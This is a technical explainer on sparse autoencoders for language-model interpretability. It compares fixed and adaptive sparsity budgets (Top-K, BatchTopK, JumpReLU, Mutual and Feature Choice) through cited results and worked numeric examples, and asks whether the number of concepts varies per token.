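# Fixed and adaptive sparsity budgets in sparse autoencoders, and what they assume about concepts per token

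## What is a sparsity budget, and what does it say about concepts per token?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the list of numbers the language model computes at one point in a text and rebuilds it from a few components, chosen from thousands or millions. Ideally, each component matches something a person can recognise, such as a country, a part of speech or an intention to deceive. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use SAEs to find these components without having to name them in advance. The sparsity budget is the number of components the designer allows. Some designs apply the same number to every piece of text, while others fix only an average.

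### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes one vector per token, called the token's activation. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, this vector has 512 entries. In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. The vector at any layer therefore equals the initial embedding plus the outputs of every component up to that point (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and many SAEs take it as their input.

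According to the linear representation hypothesis, the concepts in an activation add up too. A concept here is a property that the model itself represents. Barez and colleagues describe it as a reusable unit of information that keeps its identity across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. On this hypothesis each concept has a fixed direction w in the space of activations, and the activation x on a token is a weighted sum:

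x ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each weight a measures how strongly the concept is present on that token, and for most concepts on most tokens it is zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to take seriously the idea that concepts are stored as directions. First, word vectors support a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Second, a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a concept stored as a direction in one step.

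There is good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. Barez and colleagues list a series of counterexamples to the strong version, that all concepts are directions. In one, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also discusses, some models appear to lay out days, months and years on circles in a two-dimensional plane, although a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional concepts. An SAE can only use directions, but it still returns a reconstruction when given a circle, and nothing in the output shows the mismatch.

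### More concepts than dimensions

SAEs are needed because single neurons often respond to unrelated things instead of each representing one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four,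 as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Directions that are not quite perpendicular interfere with each other, so a reading along one picks up a little of the others. Whether this does harm depends on how many concepts are present at once. Shi and colleagues give an example with three concepts in a plane, at angles of 120° to one another. If only one is present, a simple decoder that discards negative readings recovers it exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where no concepts are present. More generally, compressed sensing theory shows that a suitable code needs a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(d/k) to recover k concepts out of d possible ones. The number of dimensions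 needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of concepts, but almost in proportion to the number present on a single input, which here is the number of concepts per token.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to a mix of features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable components even where there is no superposition.

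### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder computes a score for each of its units and sets negative scores to zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

E is a matrix of weights, b and c are offsets, and training sets all of them along with the directions d. The units are called latents, and a latent is active on a token when its z is above zero. The dictionary is the set of directions, one per latent. It has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues, for example, focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Classical dictionary methods run a separate search for the best z on every input. Bricken and colleagues preferred the one-step encoder partly because it scales to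 billions of examples, and partly because they worried that an elaborate search might recover concepts that the language model itself can't access.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, state the early standard form:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The other term is a penalty that favours sparse solutions, weighted by a coefficient λ that the designer picks. Researchers also fix the length of each dictionary direction at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to match.

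Papers measure reconstruction quality in more than one way. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations gives the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain. A more practical measure is how much worse the language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x inside it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call their version "loss recovered", where a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. The two kinds of measure can disagree, because a small error in an important direction can worsen predictions more than a large error elsewhere.

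### L0, and the penalty that stood in for it

L0 is the number of latents active on a token, but papers often use the same symbol for the average of that number over many tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. The average L0 was below 300 in all three, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

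Early designers could not set L0 directly, because a count changes in jumps and has a slope of zero everywhere else, which gives gradient descent no signal. They instead penalised the L1 norm, the sum of the activations in the loss above, and accepted whatever count resulted. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) works through the simplest case, a single concept with a true strength of 1. The SAE picks the activation a that minimises (a − 1)² + λa, which is 1 − λ/2, so λ = 1 gives half the true value. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every concept, and any concept weaker than that amount disappears. In Pythia-70m, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original length in every layer but the last. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) later isolated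 the effect in a toy model by re-optimising the strengths while keeping the same latents active. This closed 91.2% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap and raised its activations by 22.5%. It changed the activations of a Top-K autoencoder, which keeps a set number of latents and has no L1 penalty, by only −0.05%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues addressed shrinkage by separating the decision whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength. Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which the next section explains, avoid the L1 penalty and control the count more directly.

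### What a limit means for the token "Canada"

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", where a model's activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". If these are the only four directions, they are perpendicular to one another, and their strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 1, then the squared length of the activation is 9 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 15.

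An SAE whose dictionary contains exactly these directions, and which may use four latents, reconstructs the activation without error. With a limit of three, it has to leave something out. Dropping "noun" produces an error of 1, about 7% of the total. Training may also get around the limit by blending two concepts into one latent, which a later section discusses. With a limit of six, two latents are left over. They can stay at zero if the design permits it. Otherwise they have to fit noise or split a concept that one latent already covered. The active latents match the concepts only when there are four of them, so a designer who picks the number is in effect guessing how many concepts "Canada" contains.

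Treating the sparsity budget as only a practical setting seems fair for someone who wants a compact summary of an activation. More active latents improve the reconstruction, fewer make the explanation shorter, and the balance between them is a matter of taste. Rajamanoharan and colleagues take a related position on superposition, that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if the hypothesis turned out to be partly false. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue instead that L0 has a correct value and that treating it as a free parameter is a mistake. The budget stops being a matter of taste when someone uses an SAE as a detector, because they then read an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent. That reading is safe only if the budget was large enough to cover every concept present.

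### Three claims that are easy to run together

A fixed budget for each token goes with the assumption that every token holds the same number of concepts. Taken literally, this means that a comma holds as many concepts as "Canada". In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) attribute this assumption to Top-K, and they designed their own method to drop it.

*The designer knows the average number.* A designer who accepts that the number of concepts varies between tokens may still need to know the average. In a toy model from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each of five concepts is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 5 × 0.4 = 2. If the concepts occurred independently, only about 35% of inputs would hold exactly two, while about 8% would hold none and 1% all five. The researchers know the average because they chose the probabilities, but nobody has such a list for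 a real language model. The L0 of a trained SAE does not supply the average either. With the same penalty, Wright and Sharkey obtained average L0s from 13 to 81 across the layers of Pythia-70m. Later layers may hold more concepts, or their activations may be larger, so that a penalty which subtracts a constant amount eliminates fewer of them. We cannot tell which from the L0s alone.

Converting a number of latents into a number of concepts requires assuming that one latent stands for one concept. Older papers obscure this assumption by using "feature" for both. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that was inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another Arabic-specific latent was active instead. Further latents also contributed to the script, including one for the first token of characters that the model splits in two. Several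 latents thus represented one human concept. A latent's direction can also match a concept without the latent being active when the concept is present. In Bal's toy model, 22 concepts had a closely matching direction in a well-trained SAE, but for two of them the matching latent was never active when the concept was present. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22. These rates come from a tiny synthetic model and should not carry over to large ones.

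It is also unclear what counts as one concept. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed firmly to none. They were confident that "cat" and "car" are two features and that "cat plus car" is a mixture, but it is less obvious how to count "noun" and "proper noun". Whether "Canada" holds four concepts or five depends on how such cases are counted. Synthetic data avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the concepts are. In a trained language model, the number of concepts on a token depends partly on how a concept is defined, and any sparsity budget inherits that ambiguity.

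Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others. If an SAE reconstructs better when its L0 can vary between tokens, that is evidence against the claim that every token has the same number of concepts. It does not show that the average L0 was right, or that each extra latent active on a token corresponds to an extra concept.

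## How do Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU decide what is active, and what does each assume?

Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU share the encoder and decoder of a standard SAE but use different rules to select which latents are active. The encoder gives each latent a score, s = E(x − b) + c. The selection rule then passes some scores to the decoder unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which determines both how many latents are active and how much of the activation is lost in the reconstruction.

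A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Take three tokens, A, B and C, and a dictionary of four latents with these scores:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose the four directions are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one) and each score equals the true strength of its direction in the activation. Then one direction dominates A, while B is spread almost evenly over all four. The designer allows two latents per token, or six in all.

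### Top-K: the same number for every token

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied Top-K to GPT-2 Small and GPT-4, adapting an autoencoder that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. The rule ranks the scores on each token, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

Training minimises the reconstruction error alone. It needs no sparsity penalty, because the rule already enforces the limit.

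In the example, Top-K keeps the scores 9 and 0.4 on A, 3 and 2.5 on B, and 4 and 1.5 on C. With orthonormal directions, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores, which is 0.13 on A, 7.24 on B and 0.41 on C, or 7.78 in total. B accounts for 93% of the error, yet Top-K uses one of its six places for A's 0.4, which reduces the error by only 0.16.

Gao and colleagues favour Top-K partly because it removes the L1 penalty and the shrinkage it causes. Re-optimising the strengths of the active latents, as Bal later did in a toy model, raised them on average in ReLU SAEs but not in Top-K SAEs. This correction closed only part of the reconstruction gap between the two designs, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of Top-K's advantage. Top-K also lets the designer set L0 directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach it. At a given L0, Top-K reconstructed better than ReLU,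 by a margin that grew with dictionary size.

The fourth reason is that dropping weak scores removes activations that do not fit a latent's main pattern. To test this, the researchers generated simple descriptions of the token sequences that activate each latent. The share of activations these descriptions covered was more than 1.5 times as large for Top-K SAEs as for ReLU SAEs, with only slightly lower precision.

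Top-K can leave some latents permanently unused. A latent that never ranks among the k highest contributes nothing to any reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and cannot improve. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty can also have dead latents. In the largest one that Templeton and colleagues trained, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

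Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They started training with the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to the same direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss, which works as follows:

1. Compute the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead latents, select those with the highest scores on this token. Bussmann and colleagues, who reuse the method, give 512 as the usual number.
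3. Use only these latents to build an estimate ê of the missing part.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32.

Dead latents thus receive a gradient from the error left by the active ones. They do not contribute to x̂, so the budget stays at k. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

In a Top-K SAE, k is the maximum number of active latents per token. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, so a latent in the top k stays inactive if its score is zero or negative. Training curves with and without the ReLU were indistinguishable, because the k largest scores are almost always positive when k is reasonable. A Top-K SAE therefore has k active latents on nearly every token, including tokens with fewer than k concepts. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and say that ideally they would constrain the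 average L0.

### BatchTopK: one competition for the whole batch

Bussmann and colleagues made that change by pooling the scores of all n tokens in a training batch and keeping the n × k highest. Their batches held 4,096 tokens. With a dictionary of 12,288 latents and k = 32, the rule keeps 131,072 of about 50 million scores, regardless of how they are distributed across the tokens. The loss is otherwise the same as in Top-K, including the auxiliary term.

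BatchTopK keeps the six highest scores in the example, which are 9, 4, 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.8. A and C get one latent each and B gets four. The squared error falls from 7.78 to 2.95, with 0.29 on A, 0 on B and 2.66 on C. No other choice of six scores gives a lower error, because BatchTopK drops the scores with the smallest squares.

The improvement comes partly from dropping C's second latent. Top-K kept that latent, which scored 1.5, but BatchTopK drops it because B's weakest score is 1.8. If B had been in a different batch, C might have kept it. During training, this adds some noise. After training, it would be a serious defect, because the concepts an SAE detects in a text would depend on which unrelated texts were in the same batch.

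Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the competition with a fixed threshold once training is over. For each of a number of batches they find the smallest positive activation that survived the selection, and they average these minima:

θ = average over batches of min{z : z > 0}

From then on, the SAE keeps every score that reaches θ, regardless of the other tokens. If the example were a typical batch, θ would be 1.8. A new token with four scores of 2 would keep all of them, and one with four scores of 1.7 would keep none. The average count is no longer guaranteed to be k, and stays near k only if new texts resemble those used to estimate θ.

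Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with Top-K by training SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with k at 16, 32 and 64. At equal average L0, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error on both models and degraded their predictions less. With BatchTopK, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 across inputs.

The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and damaged predictions less at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower reconstruction error at every level, but it damaged predictions less only at k = 16. At k = 32 and 64, JumpReLU damaged them less. The researchers did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK's latents. They inferred from the method's similarity to Top-K that its latents would be about as interpretable as Top-K's.

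Better reconstruction is limited evidence that an SAE has captured the structure of activations. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but this would reveal nothing about their structure.

### JumpReLU: a threshold for every latent

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own positive threshold θ and let training set it:

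JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU uses a threshold because an encoder's score is high when a concept is present but often still slightly positive when it is absent. ReLU lets these small false positives through. Lowering the offset c would remove them, but it would also reduce every genuine activation by the same amount, which is shrinkage again. A threshold removes the false positives and leaves the scores above it unchanged.

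With separate thresholds, C could keep its second latent. If latent 2 has a threshold of 1 and the others have thresholds of 1.6, latent 2 is active on B, at 2.5, and on C, at 1.5, but not on A, at 0.4. A, B and C then have one, four and two active latents, and the squared error is 0.70. That is seven active latents in total, one more than BatchTopK used. To get back to six, the SAE would have to raise the threshold of latent 4 and drop B's 1.8, which would increase the error to 3.94. As long as the scores are accurate and the directions are orthonormal, per-latent thresholds cannot give a lower error than a single cutoff with the same total count.

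The loss charges a fixed amount λ for every active latent:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · L0

Unlike the L1 penalty, this penalty does not depend on how strongly a latent is active, so it does not tend to shrink activations. The thresholds are hard to train because the loss on a single token changes only in jumps as θ moves, which again leaves gradient descent with no slope to follow.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by considering the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. Raising a latent's threshold by a tiny amount switches it off on the tokens where its score was just above the old threshold. On those tokens the reconstruction error changes and the penalty falls by λ. The slope of the average loss is therefore

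slope = (J − λ) · p(θ)

where J is the average amount of error that the latent removes when its score is exactly at the threshold, and p(θ) is the density of scores there. If J exceeds λ, a lower threshold would reduce the loss. If J is smaller than λ, a higher one would.

Few scores in a batch fall exactly on the threshold, so training estimates the slope from those in a narrow window of width ε around it. The forward pass uses the true jump, while the backward pass uses an artificial slope that is non-zero only inside the window, a method called a straight-through estimator. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because it contains few scores, and biased if the window is too wide. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used ε = 0.001 after scaling the activations to an average squared length of one. The penalty sends no gradient to the encoder or decoder weights, so they are trained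 only to reconstruct, as in Top-K, and the thresholds alone control sparsity.

"Jumping Ahead" compared JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 latents per SAE. At equal average L0, JumpReLU reconstructed at least as well as Top-K and often slightly better. Five raters, blind to the design, judged 405 latents and found those from the two designs about equally interpretable. Both designs produced some latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. These made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but 80 such latents would account for at least eight of the active latents on an average token, in SAEs whose average L0 was below 100.

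### The price of an active latent

Penalizing each active latent by λ amounts to setting a threshold of √λ on its score when the directions are orthonormal and the scores are accurate. In that case, dropping a latent with score a adds a² to the squared error, while keeping it adds λ to the loss. Keeping it therefore gives a lower loss when a² > λ, or a > √λ.

The training rule for JumpReLU leads to the same threshold. Let r be the part of the activation that the other active latents leave unexplained. Adding a latent with direction d and activation θ changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to ‖r − θd‖², so it removes

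J = 2θ(d · r) − θ²

If the directions are orthonormal and the score is accurate, d · r equals θ and J equals θ². The slope is zero when J = λ, so θ = √λ for every latent.

BatchTopK also sets a single penalty per active latent, though indirectly. In the example, any λ between 2.25 (the square of the highest dropped score) and 3.24 (the square of the lowest kept score) would produce the same selection. No single λ produces the Top-K selection, because keeping A's 0.4 requires a λ below 0.16 and dropping B's 2 requires one above 4. Top-K in effect penalizes an active latent in B at least 25 times as much as one in A. Moving one latent from A to B would add 0.16 to A's error and remove 4 from B's.

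*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the general form of this difference by writing each sparsity limit as a constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the error would fall if the limit were slightly looser. Top-K has a separate multiplier for every token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch, set so that the average number of active features per token is k.

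BatchTopK and JumpReLU are similar in this respect. A BatchTopK designer sets the average number of active features, which implies a penalty for each one, while a JumpReLU designer sets the penalty directly and gets whatever average count results. Setting the penalty is less convenient because its effect depends on the model. To get average counts close to 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B.

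Rajamanoharan and colleagues also offer a version of JumpReLU that aims at a chosen count T. It replaces the penalty with

λ(L0/T − 1)²

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended close to their L0 targets and reconstructed about as well as the standard kind. In the paper, however, the penalty applies to each token's L0, and the average squared deviation from the target equals the squared deviation of the average plus the variance. The penalty therefore discourages variation between tokens even when the average is exactly on target, which brings back a mild form of Top-K's assumption. Averaging L0 over the batch before squaring would avoid this.

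Learning a separate threshold for each latent is useful because the best threshold can differ from √λ when a latent's score is too low or too high. Suppose that latent 2's scores are too low, so that at a score of θ the unexplained part r contains 1.5θ of its direction. Then J = 3θ² − θ² = 2θ², and the best threshold is √(λ/2). With λ = 2.5, the threshold drops from 1.58 to 1.12, so C's score of 1.5 is now above it. If latent 2's scores are too high, and r contains only half of what the score indicates, J is zero. Activating the latent at that strength then removes no error, so the threshold should rise. Overlap between directions has a similar effect, because other active latents may already have accounted for part of d. A low threshold can therefore mean that a latent's weak scores are reliable, but it does not mean that the concept is important.

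### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice: budgets for latents

In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) treats the selection rule as a way to allocate a limited number of activations. The scores of a batch form a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each latent, as in the example. The designer allows M active cells in total, where M is k times the number of tokens. Top-K keeps the k highest scores in each row, while Mutual Choice keeps the M highest scores anywhere in the grid. Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at about the same time.

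Feature Choice activates latent i on the mᵢ tokens in each batch where its score is highest. A token may have any number of active latents, but the designer has to choose each mᵢ, which fixes how often that latent is active.

The error depends heavily on the allowances. In the example, allowances of 3, 1, 1 and 1 for the four latents give the same selection as BatchTopK and the same error of 2.95. With allowances of 2, 2, 1 and 1, latent 1 is active on A and C but cannot be active on B, where its score is 3. C keeps its score of 1.5, but the total error rises to 9.70, which is higher than Top-K's.

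Equal allowances would suit a dictionary in which every concept is equally common. Ayonrinde found a very different pattern in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues published. When he ranked the latents by how often they were active, the frequencies closely followed a Zipf curve, the kind that also describes word frequencies:

mᵢ ∝ 1/(i + β)^α

Here i is the latent's rank. For GPT-2 Small, α was about 1 and β about 6.8, so the most frequent latent gets roughly 14 times as many tokens as the hundredth. Allowances on this curve recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal allowances. Ayonrinde trained first with Mutual Choice and then, optionally, fine-tuned with Feature Choice. On one layer of GPT-2 Small, both versions recovered more performance than Top-K at the same sparsity, though he did not tune the settings extensively.

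The rarest latents were active less often than the curve predicts. Ayonrinde interprets this as a lack of training, since a latent that is seldom active receives few updates, becomes less useful and eventually dies. He calls a latent "dying" if it belongs to the least frequent quarter and is active less than 60% as often as the curve predicts. An extra loss, modelled on the one for dead latents, then trains the dying latents on the reconstruction error. But a latent could also fall below the curve because its concept is that rare. The curve describes how often latents were active in Top-K SAEs, not how often concepts occur in the language model.

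The same doubt applies to the finding that Feature Choice left no latents dead, even in dictionaries of 16 million and 34 million. This does not show that every latent represents a concept. The rule guarantees the result by making each latent active on its highest-scoring tokens in every batch or every few batches. Ayonrinde's batches contained 1,536 tokens, so a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear in about one batch in 650. A latent for that concept would have to be active mostly on tokens without it, which is why Ayonrinde says that batches need to be large.

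Top-K, BatchTopK, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice all assume that a higher score means a more important latent, which Ayonrinde calls the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. In the orthonormal case this is exactly right for squared error, since dropping a latent with score a adds a² to the error. JumpReLU needs only a weaker version, because it discards a latent's low scores without comparing them with the scores of other latents, which may have different natural scales. None of these rules can distinguish low scores that matter for what the language model does next from those that don't. ReLU keeps the ones that matter, but it also keeps the noise around them.

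### What the rules assume about the shape of concepts

The rule also affects which concepts a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies this through a latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which the latent is active. A latent can isolate a concept only if its receptive field can take the shape of the region where the concept occurs.

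Under JumpReLU, a latent is active when its score exceeds its own threshold. The score is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so the latent's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent can therefore isolate a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates it from everything else. BatchTopK with its fixed threshold has the same geometry, since it is then a JumpReLU SAE whose latents share one θ.

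Under Top-K, a latent is active when its score is among the k highest. If the encoder has no offset c, multiplying x − b by a positive number scales every score equally, so only the direction of x − b determines which latents are active. A latent's receptive field is then a union of pyramid-shaped regions with their tips at b. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that Top-K assumes angular separability, meaning that concepts lie in different directions from b.

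If token B's activation were half as strong, its scores would be 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 0.9. Top-K would keep the same two latents, while a fixed threshold of 1.8 would leave none active. An SAE with a fixed threshold treats a weaker activation as one with fewer concepts, whereas Top-K ignores strength. Which is better depends on whether an activation's strength is related to its content.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the effect on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60° apart around the origin at alternating distances of 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. They scored each latent by its F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect detection. JumpReLU had latents with an F1 of 1 for outer clusters, but none above 0.5 for inner ones. Top-K did about equally well on both kinds and somewhat poorly overall, although it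 should have had the advantage because all six clusters lie at different angles. Training may therefore fail to find a good latent even when the geometry allows one.

Hindupur and colleagues also conclude that Top-K assumes every concept has the same dimensionality. In their analysis, concepts are mutually exclusive, with exactly one present on each input, and each may fill a space of several dimensions. An SAE needs about as many active latents to represent a concept as that space has dimensions. Top-K always activates k latents, which is too few for some concepts and more than enough for others, while JumpReLU can vary the number.

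"Canada" is a different case because it combines several concepts, each with a single direction. The two cases are the same for Top-K, since in both of them tokens differ in how many directions they need. But an extra active latent can represent either another concept on the token or another dimension of the same concept, and we can't tell which from the number of active latents.

### What the rules assume about counts

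Lubana and colleagues make the assumptions about counts explicit with a Bayesian reading of the loss. Minimising error plus penalty then amounts to finding the most probable set of activations, given the data and a prior belief about what activations look like. The penalty acts as the prior, since a larger penalty on a code corresponds to a lower prior probability. One can then ask which prior would justify each rule.

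| Rule | Number of active latents on a token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K | Always k | k |
| BatchTopK | Varies, from one distribution for all tokens | k |
| JumpReLU | Varies, from one distribution for all tokens | Not fixed in advance |

All three methods assume that, for a given number of active latents, every combination of that size is equally probable. A "country" latent would be no more likely to be active with a "North America" latent than with an "Arabic script" latent. All three also assume that the strengths of the active latents are independent of one another.

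The priors treat tokens as independent too. Formally, the joint probability of the counts on a text of T tokens is a product,

P(n₁, …, n_T) = P(n₁) · P(n₂) · … · P(n_T)

with the same distribution P at every position. BatchTopK and JumpReLU therefore drop the claim that all tokens have equally many concepts but keep the claim that position makes no difference. The fifth word of a text and the five-hundredth draw their counts from the same distribution, and a long run of crowded tokens does not make the next one any likelier to be crowded. Lubana and colleagues argue that this conflicts with how language models build up context, and the next section takes up their measurements.

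This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because the derivation covers only the loss and not the encoder. Under JumpReLU, the prior probability of a code is proportional to exp(−η · L0), where η is a positive constant. Each extra active latent therefore reduces the probability by the same factor at every position, but the number of active latents can still vary. If activations late in a text have more high scores, BatchTopK and JumpReLU will activate more latents there. Only Top-K rules this out. A similar prior follows for any method whose loss is a sum over tokens, not just these SAEs.

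A uniform penalty per active latent can still drop concepts from tokens that hold many of them. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before training. If an activation holds m concepts of equal strength in perpendicular directions, each accounts for 1/m of the squared length. Minimizing squared error plus a penalty of λ per active latent then means keeping all the concepts when m is below 1/λ and none when m is above it. Real concepts vary in strength, so the change will be more gradual, but as more concepts share an activation of fixed length, each still becomes weaker and more of them fall below the threshold. An adaptive rule gives more latents to tokens with many strong scores, which are not always the tokens with the most concepts.

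Lubana and colleagues also prove what happens when the budget is too small for the local structure of the activations. Suppose the language model's activations fill a smooth m-dimensional patch near some activation, and the SAE has only K < m active latents there. Any fixed set of K latents can produce only a K-dimensional set of reconstructions, which cannot cover the patch. If the error is still low, the SAE must be using different sets of latents in different parts of the patch. Two almost identical activations can then have different active latents, even though nothing in the language model changes abruptly between them. The proof does not depend on how the SAE chose its K latents, so it also applies to BatchTopK and JumpReLU wherever their thresholds let through fewer latents than the patch has dimensions.

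## Does the number of concepts vary from token to token?

The number of concepts almost certainly varies from token to token, but nobody has counted concepts token by token in a real language model. Researchers have measured related quantities: how many latents an adaptive SAE uses on each token, how many latents it takes to reconstruct clusters of different dimension, and how widely activations spread at different positions in a text. All of these vary, but they can do so even when the number of concepts is constant.

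### Active latents on real text

Bussmann and colleagues plotted a histogram of active latents per token for one of their BatchTopK SAEs, and the counts ranged from one to more than 80. A separate peak at the low end came from the beginning-of-text token, a marker placed before each text. They consider this an advantage of BatchTopK, because the marker's activation contains little information and Top-K would still use k latents on it.

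But the peak has a simpler explanation. In GPT-2 and Gemma, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Nothing comes before the marker, so its activation is the same vector in every text. One latent pointing in that direction can reconstruct the vector, however many concepts the vector combines. Training also provided many chances to learn that latent. It used a billion tokens in sequences of at most 128, so if every sequence began with the marker, the same vector appeared almost eight million times.

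The first token's activation is also unusual in size. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), citing work by Sun and colleagues, notes that a few entries of the activation grow very large, mostly on the first token and on delimiters such as punctuation. More than 98% of vocabulary items get these large entries when they come first, so the effect depends mainly on the token's position and not on its content.

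The spread in active latents among ordinary tokens is better evidence that the number of concepts varies. It is consistent with BatchTopK's lower reconstruction error at the same average L0, since letting some tokens use more latents than others would help little if all tokens needed the same number. But BatchTopK keeps the highest-scoring latents across the batch, so the histogram would still show a spread if every token held exactly 40 concepts, some strongly and some weakly.

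Evidence from outside SAE research also suggests that content is spread unevenly through text. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) describes a model that learns to replace stretches of text with a variable number of compressed tokens. Among segments of equal length, those that were harder to predict received more compressed tokens, with a correlation of 0.54 on Wikipedia and 0.49 on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Segments with more rare names also received more, with weaker correlations of 0.36 and 0.43. These results are for whole segments, not single tokens, and a segment may be hard to predict because its concepts are unusual rather than because it contains more of them.

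### Clusters of known dimension

Synthetic data lets researchers choose its structure. Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, each standing for one concept. The clusters' intrinsic dimensions, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within each, were 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. Their total variances were similar, and each cluster spread equally in all of its own directions. The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU and Top-K SAEs on the points at various sparsity levels and measured the reconstruction error as a share of each cluster's variance, so an SAE that always returned the centre of the cluster would have an error of 100%.

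With Top-K, the error on a cluster fell below 20% only once k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster required a k of about 8. In principle, five latents could be enough, because five of six perpendicular directions capture 83% of the variance. A trained SAE may need more because it also has to reproduce the cluster's centre and its latents cannot be negative.

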